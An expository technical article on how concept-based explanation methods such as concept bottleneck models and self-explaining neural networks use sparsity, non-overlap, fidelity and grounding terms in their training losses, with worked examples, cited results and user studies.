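# Sparsity, non-overlap and grounding in the training losses of concept-based explanations

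## What a concept-based explanation is, and why accuracy alone does not produce one

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction using a small number of properties that people recognise, such as a striped wing or a hooked bill, instead of pixels or single words. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird, through layers of arithmetic. Training sets the millions of numbers used in that arithmetic, and people cannot read those numbers as reasons for the prediction. Researchers have therefore looked for a unit of explanation bigger than a pixel and smaller than the final answer. A concept is a property of the input that a number or a direction inside the model represents. Its activation is a number that measures how strongly the property is present in a given input.

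### One photograph explained twice

Take a photograph of a European goldfinch that a network has classified correctly. One common explanation is a heatmap, which colours the pixels by their importance for the output and often covers most of the bird. A concept-based explanation of the same picture could look like this, with made-up numbers:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
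| Golden feathers | 2.0 | 3.0 | +6.0 |
| Red forehead | 1.0 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Long bill | 0.1 | −5.0 | −0.5 |

The contributions add up to 8.0, the score for "goldfinch". A reader can dispute any line. If the bird in the picture has no red on its forehead, the second line is wrong, and the score without it would be 5.5.

*Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017) gives a real explanation of this species with two concepts, golden feathers (contribution 63.1) and a red forehead (15.2). The method produced the numbers and one heatmap per concept, and people named the concepts by looking at the heatmaps.

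Birdwatchers seem to prefer concepts to heatmaps, with reservations. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, who looked at mock-up explanations for three of the app's identifications, two of which were wrong. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark about the heatmaps. Users liked the concepts because birders teach each other the same way, part by part. But several found the concepts too general ("long beak", "white body"), and the weights puzzled people, one of whom wondered whether 1.7 was good. Since the mock-ups did not come from Merlin's own network, the interviews are evidence about the form of explanation people want, but not about whether any method can produce it.

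### The parts that the methods share

A concept encoder, written $h$, takes the input $x$ and returns $k$ activations. A simple rule $g$ then turns the activations into a prediction:

$$f(x) = g\big(h_1(x), \dots, h_k(x)\big), \qquad \text{most often} \qquad f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, h_i(x).$$

The $w_i$ are the weights in the goldfinch table and $b$ is a constant. The encoder can be a deep network of any complexity, but the rule has to be simple enough for a reader to follow. Otherwise the model is still opaque, with the opacity now in the rule instead of the encoder. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes many of the field's best-known methods in a single notation of this kind.

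Training adjusts the model so as to make a loss small. The loss is a single number, averaged over the training examples, and for concept-based methods it usually has the form

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2 + \dots$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the error of the prediction. Each $R$ is a penalty (also called a regulariser), a quantity that is small when the concepts have some desirable property other than accuracy. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. At zero the penalty has no effect, and at a very high value training lowers the penalty even when that makes more predictions wrong. Qi and colleagues, for instance, penalised concepts that resemble one another and concepts from which one cannot rebuild the network's internal features. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*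 (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses different penalties for the $R$ terms.

A self-explaining model predicts through the concepts, and its explanation is a record of that calculation. A post-hoc method explains an already trained network $F$ and leaves it unchanged. In many post-hoc methods, the concepts and the rule form a second model that imitates the first, so $F(x)$ replaces $y$ in the loss. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, adopt this division from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls self-explaining models "interpretable" and reserves "explainable" for the post-hoc approach. The division matters for faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what the model actually computes. An explanation built on an imitation describes the imitation, and Kůr and colleagues note that the imitation's predictions may differ from the original's.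 Two of the Merlin users worried about this and asked whether the concept mock-ups meant that the AI really worked in two steps, or that a separate program had written the explanation afterwards.

Methods also differ in where the concepts come from. People can name them in advance and label examples of each, or training can find them without labels and leave people to work out what they mean. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe the bargain: labels cost an enormous amount of human work, while learned concepts cost none and deserve less trust, because nobody controls what they turn out to be. The two distinctions cut across each other:

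| | Concepts named in advance | Concepts learned without names |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining | Concept bottleneck model | Self-explaining neural network |
| Post-hoc | TCAV, which uses labelled examples to find a concept's direction inside a trained network | ICE, which breaks a layer's activations down into a few recurring directions; the method of Qi and colleagues |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turns an ordinary network into one by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and adding a penalty $\lambda \sum_i L_i(h_i(x), c_i)$ that pulls each unit towards the human label $c_i$ for its concept. The answer depends only on this layer, so a user can overwrite a concept and see how the answer changes. For example, if a model that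 grades knee arthritis mistakes an x-ray artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist could correct the "bone spur" concept and see the new grade. The design does not by itself prevent leakage, in which an activation carries more information about the answer than the concept's name covers.

Experiments on these methods keep returning to a few image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits, where a learned concept may be a diagonal stroke.
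- CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds): 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 attributes such as "wing color black". Koh and colleagues used 112 of the attributes.
- SUN: 14,340 photographs of scenes, with 102 attributes, a few of them hardly visual ("stressful").
- Animals with Attributes: photographs of animals, with a list of attributes for each species.
- ImageNet: a large general collection of photographs, whose standard version has 1,000 categories and no concept labels.

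### What a loss on accuracy alone allows

If every $\lambda$ is zero, the loss measures only prediction error, and a useless explanation can minimize it. To explain a single score $F(x)$, we can use one concept, $h_1(x) = F(x)$, with weight 1 and $b = 0$. This explanation reproduces the network's score for every input, so its error is zero. The goldfinch table shrinks to one line, "goldfinch: 8.0". Qi and colleagues describe this solution as "perfectly faithful but not interpretable". The same construction works for a self-explaining classifier with at least as many concepts as classes. The encoder does the whole classification and outputs one score per class, which the rule copies.

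Ordinary training tends in this direction. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes how each class's features in a classifier's last layer converge to their average, and how the classifier comes to pick the class with the nearest average. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), most other information about the image is lost, including what is needed to outline objects or fill in missing parts. In a fully collapsed network, every goldfinch photograph has the same last-layer activations, whether or not the forehead is visible, so an explanation built on them could convey only the species. Collapse is a limiting case, since it occurs in the last layer during the last phase of training, but it shows that a layer can lose most of what an explanation would need while the classifier stays accurate.

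Explanations made of image regions have a related weakness. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied methods in which one network selects the important parts of an input and another, trained alongside it, predicts from the selection. They showed that the selection can come to encode the prediction. For example, if the selector always kept a patch of sky at the left edge for goldfinches and at the right edge for sparrows, the predictor could get every answer right from the patch's position.

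An accurate model can also spread one idea over many units, which makes its weights hard to interpret. Suppose two of the encoder's outputs both equal the activation of golden feathers, $h_1 = h_2 = a$. The prediction depends on them only through $(w_1 + w_2)\,a$, so the weight pairs (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (103, −100) give the same predictions and the same loss. Because accuracy constrains only the sum, each weight is arbitrary, and a reader who finds −100 beside "golden feathers" has learned nothing about goldfinches. Redundancy of this general kind is common in real networks. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports that many random subsets of a layer's neurons do about as well as the whole layer on a variety of tasks. In a version of the image network ResNet50 whose training included deliberately perturbed images, a random tenth of the layer's neurons was more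 than 90% similar to the full layer on a standard measure. The degree of redundancy varied a good deal with the training method and the task.

Accuracy also does not determine which properties the units stand for. Let $a$ be the activation for golden feathers and $r$ the activation for the red forehead, so that the first two lines of the table contribute $3a + 2.5r$. If we replace these concepts with $u = a + r$ and $v = a - r$, the same contribution becomes $2.75u + 0.25v$. The new pair predicts just as well, but $v$ ("more golden than red-fronted") is not a property a birdwatcher would look for. More generally, for any invertible matrix $A$, the activations $Ah$ with weights $A^{-\top}w$ give the same sum as $h$ with $w$. There are infinitely many such mixtures, and a loss on accuracy alone has no term that favours concepts people can name.

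Koh and colleagues trained a network of this sort as a control. On CUB, it had the same 112-unit layer as their bottleneck models but no concept penalty. It misclassified 17.5% of the birds, against 19.9% for the bottleneck model trained on both terms at once. However, a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the network's activations) got 9.3% of the birds' attributes wrong, against 3.1% for the bottleneck model's own concept units. The F1 scores, which the many absent attributes do not inflate, were 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the concept units. The probe's results probably overstate how well the control represented the attributes. Koh and colleagues had assigned attributes by species, so every crow counted as black-winged if most crows did, and a layer that stored only the species could still do well on the test.

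Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in post-hoc explanations of a CUB classifier. A plain network with five concept units, trained only to imitate the classifier's score, preserved the predicted species in 100.0% of test cases, compared with 99.99% for their full method, which adds penalties. But the plain network's concept heatmaps overlapped more. They scored 0.98 on a measure of correlation for which 0 is ideal, while the full method's heatmaps scored 0.66.

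### What the extra terms have to do

Sparsity requires each prediction to rest on few concepts, which prevents a single idea from being spread over hundreds of units. Non-overlap requires concepts to differ from one another, which removes any duplicates among those few. Both are needed, since non-overlap alone would permit an explanation with four hundred distinct concepts. Even together, they allow the network's output to be the only concept, because a single concept is as sparse as an explanation can be and has nothing to overlap with.

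Ruling out that solution requires a loss term for fidelity, the amount of relevant information that the concepts preserve. Qi and colleagues required the concepts to reconstruct part of the layer they came from, which had 4,096 features in the bird experiments. Thousands of features are hard to reconstruct from one class score, so the reconstruction penalty favours several concepts that capture different aspects of the bird.

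However, concepts can be faithful to the network without being meaningful to people. The mixtures $u$ and $v$ preserve as much information as $a$ and $r$. If golden feathers and red foreheads vary independently and by the same amount, $u$ and $v$ are also uncorrelated, so a penalty on correlation between activations does not favour either pair. Sparsity helps somewhat, because a bird with golden feathers and no red forehead activates one concept in the original pair and both in the mixed pair. Even so, people may be unable to name a unit that is rarely active. Kůr and colleagues prove that good reconstruction limits how much of the network's output the concepts can miss, but they state that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation. Each concept therefore also needs grounding, which is a link to something that people recognise and can check.

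Naming a model's concepts in advance does not ensure that the model identifies them correctly, even when it classifies images accurately. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared sparse bottleneck models that used the 312 CUB attributes as their concepts. One took its concept scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, without training on the attribute labels. Another used a predictor trained on those labels. The two had similar accuracy in classifying birds (76.4% and 77.5%) and similar sparsity (roughly 14 and 11 active attributes per photograph). Of the attributes the CLIP-based model marked as active, 18% were present in the photograph, compared with 54% for the model trained on labels.

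## The self-explaining neural network and its three requirements for concepts

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried to meet these demands in one model, the self-explaining neural network (SENN). They started from linear regression, which is interpretable, and made it more flexible in stages, adding conditions meant to keep it so. Much of the vocabulary in later work comes from their three requirements for learned concepts: fidelity, diversity and grounding.

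### From linear regression to a self-explaining model

Linear regression predicts $f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$. It is easy to interpret because the inputs are measured quantities, each weight gives the size and direction of an input's influence, and the contributions add up without interacting.

The first generalisation lets the weights depend on the input. A neural network computes the weights $\theta(x)$, and the output is $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$, leaving out the constant. Marcinkevičs and Vogt relate this to the varying-coefficient models of statistics. In the goldfinch example, golden feathers might have a weight of 3.0 in a sunlit photograph and 1.0 in one taken at dusk, when colour is a poorer guide.

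Without a further condition, letting the weights depend on the input loses the interpretability of regression. For any score $F(x)$ and any nonzero input, the choice $\theta(x) = F(x)\,x/\lVert x\rVert^2$ gives $\theta(x)^\top x = F(x)$, so any network can be written as a weighted sum. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to change slowly with the input. Near any one input, the model should behave like a regression with fixed weights, although the weights may differ a lot between distant inputs.

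The second generalisation replaces raw inputs with concepts, which gives $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$. The encoder $h$ can be a set of filters designed by experts, a measure of distance to stored examples, or a second neural network. Setting $h(x) = x$ brings back the raw inputs. Finally, a more general function $g$ can take the place of the sum:

$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big).$$

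A model of this form counts as self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

- P1: $g$ is monotone and completely additively separable, which means that it splits into a sum of functions of one contribution each. No concept's effect depends on another concept's contribution.
- P2: $\partial g/\partial z_i \ge 0$ for every contribution $z_i = \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. A larger contribution never lowers the output.
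- P3: $\theta$ is locally difference-bounded by $h$. For every input $x_0$ there are numbers $\delta > 0$ and $L$ such that $\lVert x - x_0\rVert < \delta$ implies $\lVert\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\rVert \le L\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$. The weights may change only as far as the concepts do, up to a constant factor.
- P4: each $h_i(x)$ is an interpretable representation of $x$.
- P5: $k$ is small.

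The explanation of a prediction is the list of $k$ pairs $(h_i(x), \theta_i(x))$. In a classifier, each concept has one weight per class, and the explanation shows the weights for the predicted class.

Of the five conditions, only P3 has a training penalty derived from its definition. A plain sum, which all the experiments used, satisfies P1 and P2 automatically, and the designer sets $k$. The definition assumes P4, although the value of the explanation depends on it.

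The explanation also doesn't show how the weights were computed, so a reader can see that a concept counted heavily in one picture but not why it counted more there than in another. In the image experiments, the network that computed $\theta$ was larger than the encoder, which computed $h$. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the $\theta$ network had five convolutional layers and the encoder had two.

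### Deriving the stability penalty

Suppose first that the weights $\theta$ are constants and $g$ is a sum. Then $f = \theta^\top z$, where $z = h(x)$ is the vector of concept activations. The weights are the derivatives of the output with respect to the concepts, $\theta = \nabla_z f$, so a weight of 3 means what a reader would assume, that one more unit of the concept adds 3 to the score.

The aim is to keep this true, at least approximately, when $\theta$ varies with $x$. Since $\theta(x) \approx \nabla_z f$ is hard to enforce directly, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola go through the input. By the chain rule,

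$$\nabla_x f = (\nabla_z f)^\top J_x^h,$$

where $J_x^h$ is the Jacobian of $h$, the table of derivatives that records how fast each concept changes with each input. Putting $\theta(x)$ in place of $\nabla_z f$ gives a condition whose terms a computer can all calculate, and the penalty measures how far the model is from meeting it:

$$L_\theta(f) = \big\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x) \big\rVert.$$

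For a model that sums its contributions, the product rule shows what this quantity contains. The gradient of $\sum_i \theta_i(x)h_i(x)$ has one part from the changing concepts, $\theta(x)^\top J_x^h$, and another from the changing weights. Subtracting the first leaves

$$L_\theta(f) = \Big\lVert \sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\rVert.$$

In a model with one input, where $h(x) = x$ and $\theta(x) = x$, the output is $f(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the explanation shows an activation of 3 and a weight of 3, for a score of 9. A reader who trusts the weight expects an increase of 0.1 in the concept to raise the score to 9.3, but it rises to 9.61. The slope of $f$ at this point is 6, so the penalty is $6 - 3 = 3$.

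The penalty rules out one kind of empty explanation, in which every concept is constant and the weights do all the classifying. In that case $J_x^h$ is zero, so the penalty equals the full size of the gradient. But when the weights are constant, the penalty is zero for any encoder, including one whose only concept is the class score.

The condition is also weaker than P3, because changes in several weights can cancel. For example, two concepts could both stay at 1 while their weights are $t$ and $5 - t$, where $t$ varies with the input. The prediction is always 5 and the penalty is zero, yet the displayed weights can take any values that add up to 5. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the condition a proxy.

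### The full loss and the three requirements

The complete training objective is

$$L_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda L_\theta(f) + \xi L_h(x, \hat{x}),$$

where $L_y$ is the classification error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the stability penalty, and $\xi$ sets the strength of a loss on the concepts. Training adjusts the encoder and the weight network together. The last term is there to make the concepts interpretable, which for Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola means at least three things.

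Fidelity requires the concepts to preserve the relevant information in the input. The model enforces this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder $h$ compresses the input and a decoder rebuilds it as $\hat{x} = h_{\text{dec}}(h(x))$. The loss $L_h$ grows with the distance between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Like the reconstruction penalty of Qi and colleagues, this loss discourages the class-score solution, which the stability penalty allows.

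How much information the concepts retain about the input depends on how much each concept can store. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that stores a vector for each concept instead of a single number, and compares it with SENN. On CIFAR10, SENN's mean squared reconstruction error was 0.81 and the newer model's was 0.51. On the CUB birds, both models' error was 0.05.

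Diversity requires that a few non-overlapping concepts be enough to represent each input. This combines the report's sparsity and non-overlap, but the model has a mechanism only for sparsity, and the printed loss doesn't show it clearly. The term $L_h(x, \hat{x})$ compares an input with its reconstruction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola identify $\xi$ as the "sparsity strength parameter" only in the appendix, where they also give its value, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog review by one of four graduate students who rebuilt the model from scratch, treats $L_h$ as the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola probably meant the same, since they write in the main text that sparsity enforces diversity.

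On either reading, no separate term penalises overlap. A limit of two active concepts allows both to respond to the diagonal stroke of a 7, rather than one to the stroke and one to the bar. A single concept can also mix several properties, such as the thickness and roundness of a digit. The students tried to separate such mixtures with DiSENN, which uses a different autoencoder whose loss pushes the concepts towards statistical independence. In their own example explanation, two of DiSENN's concepts still overlapped.

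Grounding requires that people can understand a concept immediately. Here the model relies on a display. For concept $i$, it shows the small set of $l$ examples with the highest total activation:

$$X^i = \underset{\hat{X} \subseteq X,\; |\hat{X}| = l}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{x \in \hat{X}} h_i(x).$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also propose constructing artificial inputs that activate only one concept, but they leave this for future work. Neither procedure contributes to the loss. A person looks at the examples after training and gives the concept a meaning, and if the examples have nothing obvious in common, nothing in training corrects the concept. The examples also show only the inputs that activate a concept most strongly, which may not be typical of the inputs on which the model uses it.

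### The results of 2018

The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. They supported the claim that a network could explain itself at little cost in accuracy.

| Data | Concepts | SENN's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Learned | 99.11% at λ = 0; 98.7% at λ = 1 | Slightly above a typical LeNet, an early digit-reading network, at λ = 0 |
| CIFAR10 | Learned | 78.56% | About level with regularised networks of its size |
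| COMPAS | The raw input features | 82.02% | 78.54% for logistic regression |

COMPAS is a commercial system that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, and the task was to predict its scores from facts about each person. The model that supplied the paper's example explanations for MNIST reached 99.03% accuracy, so the stability penalty barely reduced accuracy there. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stronger penalties made the weights more stable but generally lowered accuracy, though using some penalty often improved it. The four students matched the paper's accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS but found that accuracy dropped much more as the penalty grew.

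SENN did not stay competitive for long. *Q-SENN* (2023), a successor with sparser weights, says that the original lacks accuracy and does not extend to datasets more complex than MNIST.

The stability tests compared SENN with several post-hoc methods, of which two are especially common. LIME fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of one input. SHAP divides a prediction among the input features by a rule from game theory. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to a digit, a network's predicted probability moved by at most 0.0001, while the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. For a systematic comparison they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the worst case of

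$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert \theta(x) - \theta(x')\rVert}{\lVert h(x) - h(x')\rVert}.$$

For LIME and SHAP, the explanation replaces $\theta$ and the raw input replaces $h$. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods.

The search probably favoured the competitors. It used gradients for SENN but was limited to 40 tries per input for LIME and 200 for the rest, so it was more likely to miss their worst cases. When the concepts are learned, the scale of the ratio is a bigger problem. If we multiply all activations by 10 and divide all weights by 10, every prediction stays the same but $\hat{L}$ falls by a factor of 100, so comparing this ratio with one based on pixels means little. The comparison is fairer on tabular data, where SENN used the raw features.

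### Why the tests say little about understanding

Much of this evidence comes from experiments without learned concepts. For COMPAS and the UCI datasets (small public tables, including the breast cancer data), the encoder was $h(x) = x$, so the units of explanation were input columns such as the number of prior offences. Those results are evidence about the weights, but not about whether a network finds concepts that people understand.

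The faithfulness test has a similar limit. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed one feature at a time by setting its weight to zero, and checked whether removing features with higher weights caused larger drops in the predicted probability. They ran this test on MNIST with learned concepts and on the UCI data. But in a model that adds up contributions, deleting concept $i$ lowers the score by exactly $\theta_i(x)h_i(x)$. A good result therefore follows largely from the model's design, even if nobody can say what the concept is.

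The evidence about the concepts themselves was a set of pictures that the authors interpreted. On MNIST they deliberately allowed only a handful of concepts. One seemed to represent diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and another stylised 2s. The CIFAR10 concepts were mostly colours and simple patterns such as stripes. One explanation helped diagnose an error in which the model mistook a deer for a ship, apparently because of a blue background. No outside participants named the concepts or used them to predict the model's behaviour.

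The four students could not reproduce the impression that the explanations were intelligible. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* reports that explanations that made sense were hard to find and unrepresentative of the model's output. The review cautions that many factors influence such an experiment, and judging explanations by eye is as subjective in a replication as in the original. Still, if good examples are rare, a few of them are not enough to support the method. De Santis and colleagues later ran the kind of test that was missing, asking 72 people to pick the image that best represented a concept, spot an intruder among a concept's images, and name what the images shared.

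Even the stability result covers only half of the explanation, because the penalty and the measure $\hat{L}$ both concern the weights, while a reader also sees the activations. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, searched for small changes to an image that would alter the activations but not the prediction. They could make a handwritten 9 produce concept activations close to those of a 2 while the model still classified it as a 9. Across the MNIST test set, the concept activations of altered digits were often closer to those of a digit from another class than the activations of unaltered digits in the same class were to one another. The weights hardly changed, so the stability penalty had worked, but the 2018 loss has no corresponding term for the encoder.

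### How direct successors changed the recipe

*Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still uses the three terms of the original loss unchanged. Other researchers kept the idea of computing a prediction from learned concepts but replaced the loss terms they found inadequate.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022) designed *C-SENN* to learn concepts for street scenes. The original network could not run on these images because its decoder was large and it had to compute a Jacobian for each one. They replaced reconstruction with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent related examples similarly and unrelated ones differently. One term makes concept activations similar for images that call for the same driving action. Another penalises correlation between different concepts, providing the overlap term that the 2018 original lacked. C-SENN's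 average F1 score over four driving actions was 0.618, compared with 0.539 for their earlier, non-contrastive version and 0.610 for a concept bottleneck model trained on human labels. Its concepts correlated little with one another or with the dataset's 21 human-labelled concepts. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that concepts unlike the human-labelled ones could offer new insights. However, the low correlation with human labels would also fit concepts that people cannot name, and they did not test this with users.

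In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) aimed for concepts that still apply when the domain changes, for example from photographs to clip art. They kept the autoencoder, wrote the sparsity penalty explicitly as $\lambda\lVert h(x)\rVert_1$ (the sum of the absolute activations), and left out the stability penalty. A contrastive term makes the concepts insensitive to changes such as cropping. Their "grounding" term pulls each image's activations towards a prototype, which is an average over images of the same class from both domains. In a transfer from MNIST to USPS, another set of handwritten digits, they report an accuracy of 0.60, against 0.43 for SENN. This grounding makes concepts consistent, but it does not link them to human meanings. It may also make them resemble class scores, since the prototypes belong to classes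 and the experiments used as many concepts as classes.

Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (CVPR 2022), removed the computationally demanding network that computes $\theta(x)$. An ordinary image classifier makes the prediction, and a small branch extracts concepts from its features and predicts the class again from those concepts. The loss penalises poor reconstruction and disagreement between the two predictions, but has no term for sparsity or overlap. Without concept labels, the ordinary classifier reached 91.68% accuracy on CIFAR10 and 65.09% on ImageNet, compared with 84.50% and 58.55% for SENN built on the same type of network. Predicting from the concepts gave 90.86% and 59.73%. On ImageNet the two predictions agreed for only 90.22% of the images, so for about a tenth of them the concepts explain an answer that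 the model did not give.

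## Sparsity penalties: what is made sparse, and how

Self-explaining networks limit the number of concepts because their designers assume that people cannot use a long list. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption with 125 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### How many concepts people can use

Each participant looked at ten photographs of scenes and guessed which of four possible scene types a classifier had predicted for each. Three groups first marked which concepts on a list were present, and the scores for the four types changed as they did so. The list had 8, 16 or 32 concepts, depending on the group. A fourth group had no list and compared each photograph with example images of each type.

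| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions of the classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With longer lists, people took more time and overlooked more of the concepts in the picture, but they predicted the output about equally well. The reason to prefer short explanations is therefore that people can check them with less effort and fewer mistakes.

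Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing a chart of how many of the classifier's predictions each one accounted for. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32. They add that developers debugging a model might accept longer explanations than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

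A short explanation can still be bad if it names concepts that are absent from the image. Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each, but not the correct classes, and asked whether the model had probably classified each image correctly. Participants' average trust in a model had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of its active concepts that were present in the images. The correlation with sparsity was 0.63 and not statistically significant.

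### What a penalty can count

"Few concepts" can refer to three different quantities:

- Concepts active per input: how many of the activations $h_i(x)$ are nonzero for one photograph.
- Concepts used per class: how many nonzero weights lead to one class, whatever the photograph.
- Size of the concept set: the total number $k$ of concepts in the model.

Limiting one of these quantities still lets the others vary widely. A model that uses five concepts for each of 200 bird species needs 1,000 concepts if no two species share one, but ten are enough to give every species its own combination. The lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested were shared by all four scene types, so their limit of 32 is closest to a limit on the concept set. Most of the methods below have far larger sets and restrict the other two quantities. Restricting either one shortens the explanation, because a concept contributes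 to a score only if its activation and its weight are both nonzero.

### L1, L0, gates and top-k

The L1 penalty is the sum of absolute values, $\lambda \sum_i |h_i|$. To see its effect, suppose that the rest of the loss favours the value $a$ for one activation, and that moving away from it costs $\tfrac12(h-a)^2$. Then

$$\min_h\; \tfrac12 (h-a)^2 + \lambda |h| \quad\text{has the solution}\quad h = \operatorname{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\lambda,\, 0).$$

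For positive $h$, the slope of this cost is $h - a + \lambda$, which is zero at $h = a - \lambda$. If $a$ lies between 0 and $\lambda$, that point is negative, so the cost increases for all positive $h$ and the best value is exactly zero. This rule, known as soft thresholding, sets activations below $\lambda$ to zero and subtracts $\lambda$ from the rest. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the goldfinch's activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The activation for the red forehead is halved even though the forehead is unchanged, and the score drops from 8.0 to 5.75 if the weights stay the same.

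The same kind of rescaling that distorts SENN's stability measure can also lower an L1 penalty on activations. Halving every activation and doubling every weight halves the penalty but removes no concepts. The penalty works as intended only if something else limits the weights.

An L0 penalty counts the nonzero activations and ignores their size. In the same one-variable problem, it leaves $a$ unchanged if $|a| > \sqrt{2\lambda}$ and otherwise sets it to zero. With $\lambda = 0.125$ the cut-off is again 0.5, so the goldfinch's activations of 2.0 and 1.0 stay the same. The score is 8.5 because only the small negative contribution from the long bill disappears. L0 is hard to train with because the count stays flat and then jumps, which gives gradient descent no useful slope to follow. Trying every subset of the 312 CUB attributes instead would take $2^{312}$ attempts.

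Gates get around this by making the count a matter of probability. Panousis and Marcos multiply each concept by a gate $z_i$ between 0 and 1. A learned matrix computes a number $\varphi_i$ for each gate from the image, so every photograph has its own selection of concepts. For the L0 version they use the hard-concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \varphi_i}{\beta}\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big).$$

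Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number into that range, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the gate switches. The constant $\gamma$ is just below 0 and $\zeta$ is just above 1. With $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$, for example, $s = 0.05$ stretches to −0.04, which clips to 0, while $s = 0.95$ becomes 1. The gate can therefore shut completely, yet its probability of being open changes smoothly with $\varphi_i$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities.

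A Bernoulli gate is 1 with probability $\sigma(\varphi_i)$ and otherwise 0. Training fits these probabilities by variational inference, which penalises them for differing from a prior assumption. A prior under which most gates are 0 produces sparse selections. Panousis and Marcos compared both kinds of gate with gates under an L1 penalty. For all three, they applied a threshold after training and retrained the classifier on the remaining concepts. At similar sparsity, the three had similar classification accuracy but differed in how often the selected concepts were correct.

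Top-k selection needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. It does not shrink the values it keeps, and the designer knows in advance how many there will be. But that number is the same for every image, whether the bird is in full view or half hidden by leaves. On CUB, a model limited to the 32 strongest attributes classified 60.7% of the birds correctly, against 77.5% for the label-trained model described earlier, which used Bernoulli gates and had far fewer active attributes. A likely reason is that the gates were trained to select attributes that help tell species apart, whereas the strongest attributes may be ones that most birds have.

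### Entropy and FLINT

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. The softmax function first turns the activations $v$ into proportions:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is largest when all activations are equal and approaches zero when one dominates. Four made-up codes, each with four concepts, show how it differs from the other measures:

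| Code | L0 | L1 | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.26 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 | 0.26 |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.37 |

The codes (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same L1 norm, although the first uses four concepts and the second uses one. Their entropies differ when a softmax turns the activations into proportions. The first code has four proportions of 0.25 and an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The second has proportions of about 0.948 for the active concept and 0.017 for each of the other three, so its entropy is about 0.26.

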